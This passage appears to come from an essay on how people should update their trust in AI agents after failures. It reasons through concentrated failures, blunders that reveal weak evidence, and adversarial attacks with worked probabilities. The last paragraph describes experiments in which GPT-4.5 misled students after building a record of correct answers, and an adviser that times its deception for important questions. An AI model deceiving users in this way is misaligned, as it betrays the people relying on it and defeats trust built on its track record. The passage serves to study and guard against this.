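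The known rate has to cover the conditions in which the agent now works and the kind of harm it has now done. A thousand careful tests with a small inbox are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a large one. If the tests counted only minor errors, a serious accident is new information even when the overall number of failures is as expected.

Failures that are concentrated in one kind of setting call for a narrower response. Imagine an agent that always fails in 1% of mazes and fails in the rest once in 10,000 attempts. If it fails in a maze, the probability that this is one of the bad mazes is

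0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99

The agent will almost certainly fail if it tries the same maze again. In a new maze drawn at random, its chance of failure is still about 1%. Someone who knows this should keep the agent out of that maze and others like it, and trust it as much as before everywhere else. By the same reasoning, a Go player who knows about KataGo's trouble with rings can keep using its advice about openings.

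*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) similarly argues that when a car both drives and talks to its passengers, a wrong explanation, a forgotten preference and a failed manoeuvre should affect different expectations. A pleasant conversation after a driving error might make passengers willing to ride again before the driving has improved. The paper therefore recommends judging an attempt to repair trust by what people later let the car do, as well as by how they feel immediately afterwards.

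It is hard to know which mazes are alike. A user who sees a robot arm drop a cup may not know whether the cause was the cup, the lighting or the position of the camera. Until someone finds out, it is reasonable to trust the robot less in every situation that might share the cause. The developer can run tests to narrow down the cause, so distrust that is sensible for the user may be too broad for the developer. The clarity that Anthis and colleagues describe is useful here, because a company that publishes where its agent fails gives users a reason to limit their distrust.

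Some blunders should lower trust broadly because they show that earlier successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. If a robot fetches the soup when someone has asked for the tomato sauce, its previous successes no longer show that it follows instructions. Similarly, if an agent runs past a coin to the end of the level, it may not have been looking for the coin in the thousands of levels where it appeared to be. Whether such a blunder happens at all therefore matters more than how often it happens. The robot may still be very good at gripping objects, and the agent may still be very good at jumping over obstacles.

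A blunder that an adversary has caused says little about how often the agent will fail when nobody is attacking it. It says a great deal about what will happen when somebody is. Suppose an agent normally fails once in 1,000 uses, but an attack makes it fail 90% of the time. If attackers account for 1% of uses, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 1%

That is ten times the normal rate. If attackers account for 5% of uses, the overall rate is about 4.6%. Someone who uses the agent privately can reasonably trust it as much as before, but a company that offers it to the public should trust it much less until the company has defended the agent and searched for new attacks.

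Users have more trouble judging an adviser that may be working against them, because it can choose when to be wrong. The students whom GPT-4.5 misled after four correct answers would have been reasonable to trust it if it made only honest mistakes. But four correct answers are weak evidence about an adviser that may be waiting for an important question to mislead them. Students in these experiments were also poor at telling honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Even when they knew that the model was often wrong, they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations. For important decisions, a user whose adviser may be hostile needs a way to check the answer that doesn't depend on the adviser's record.
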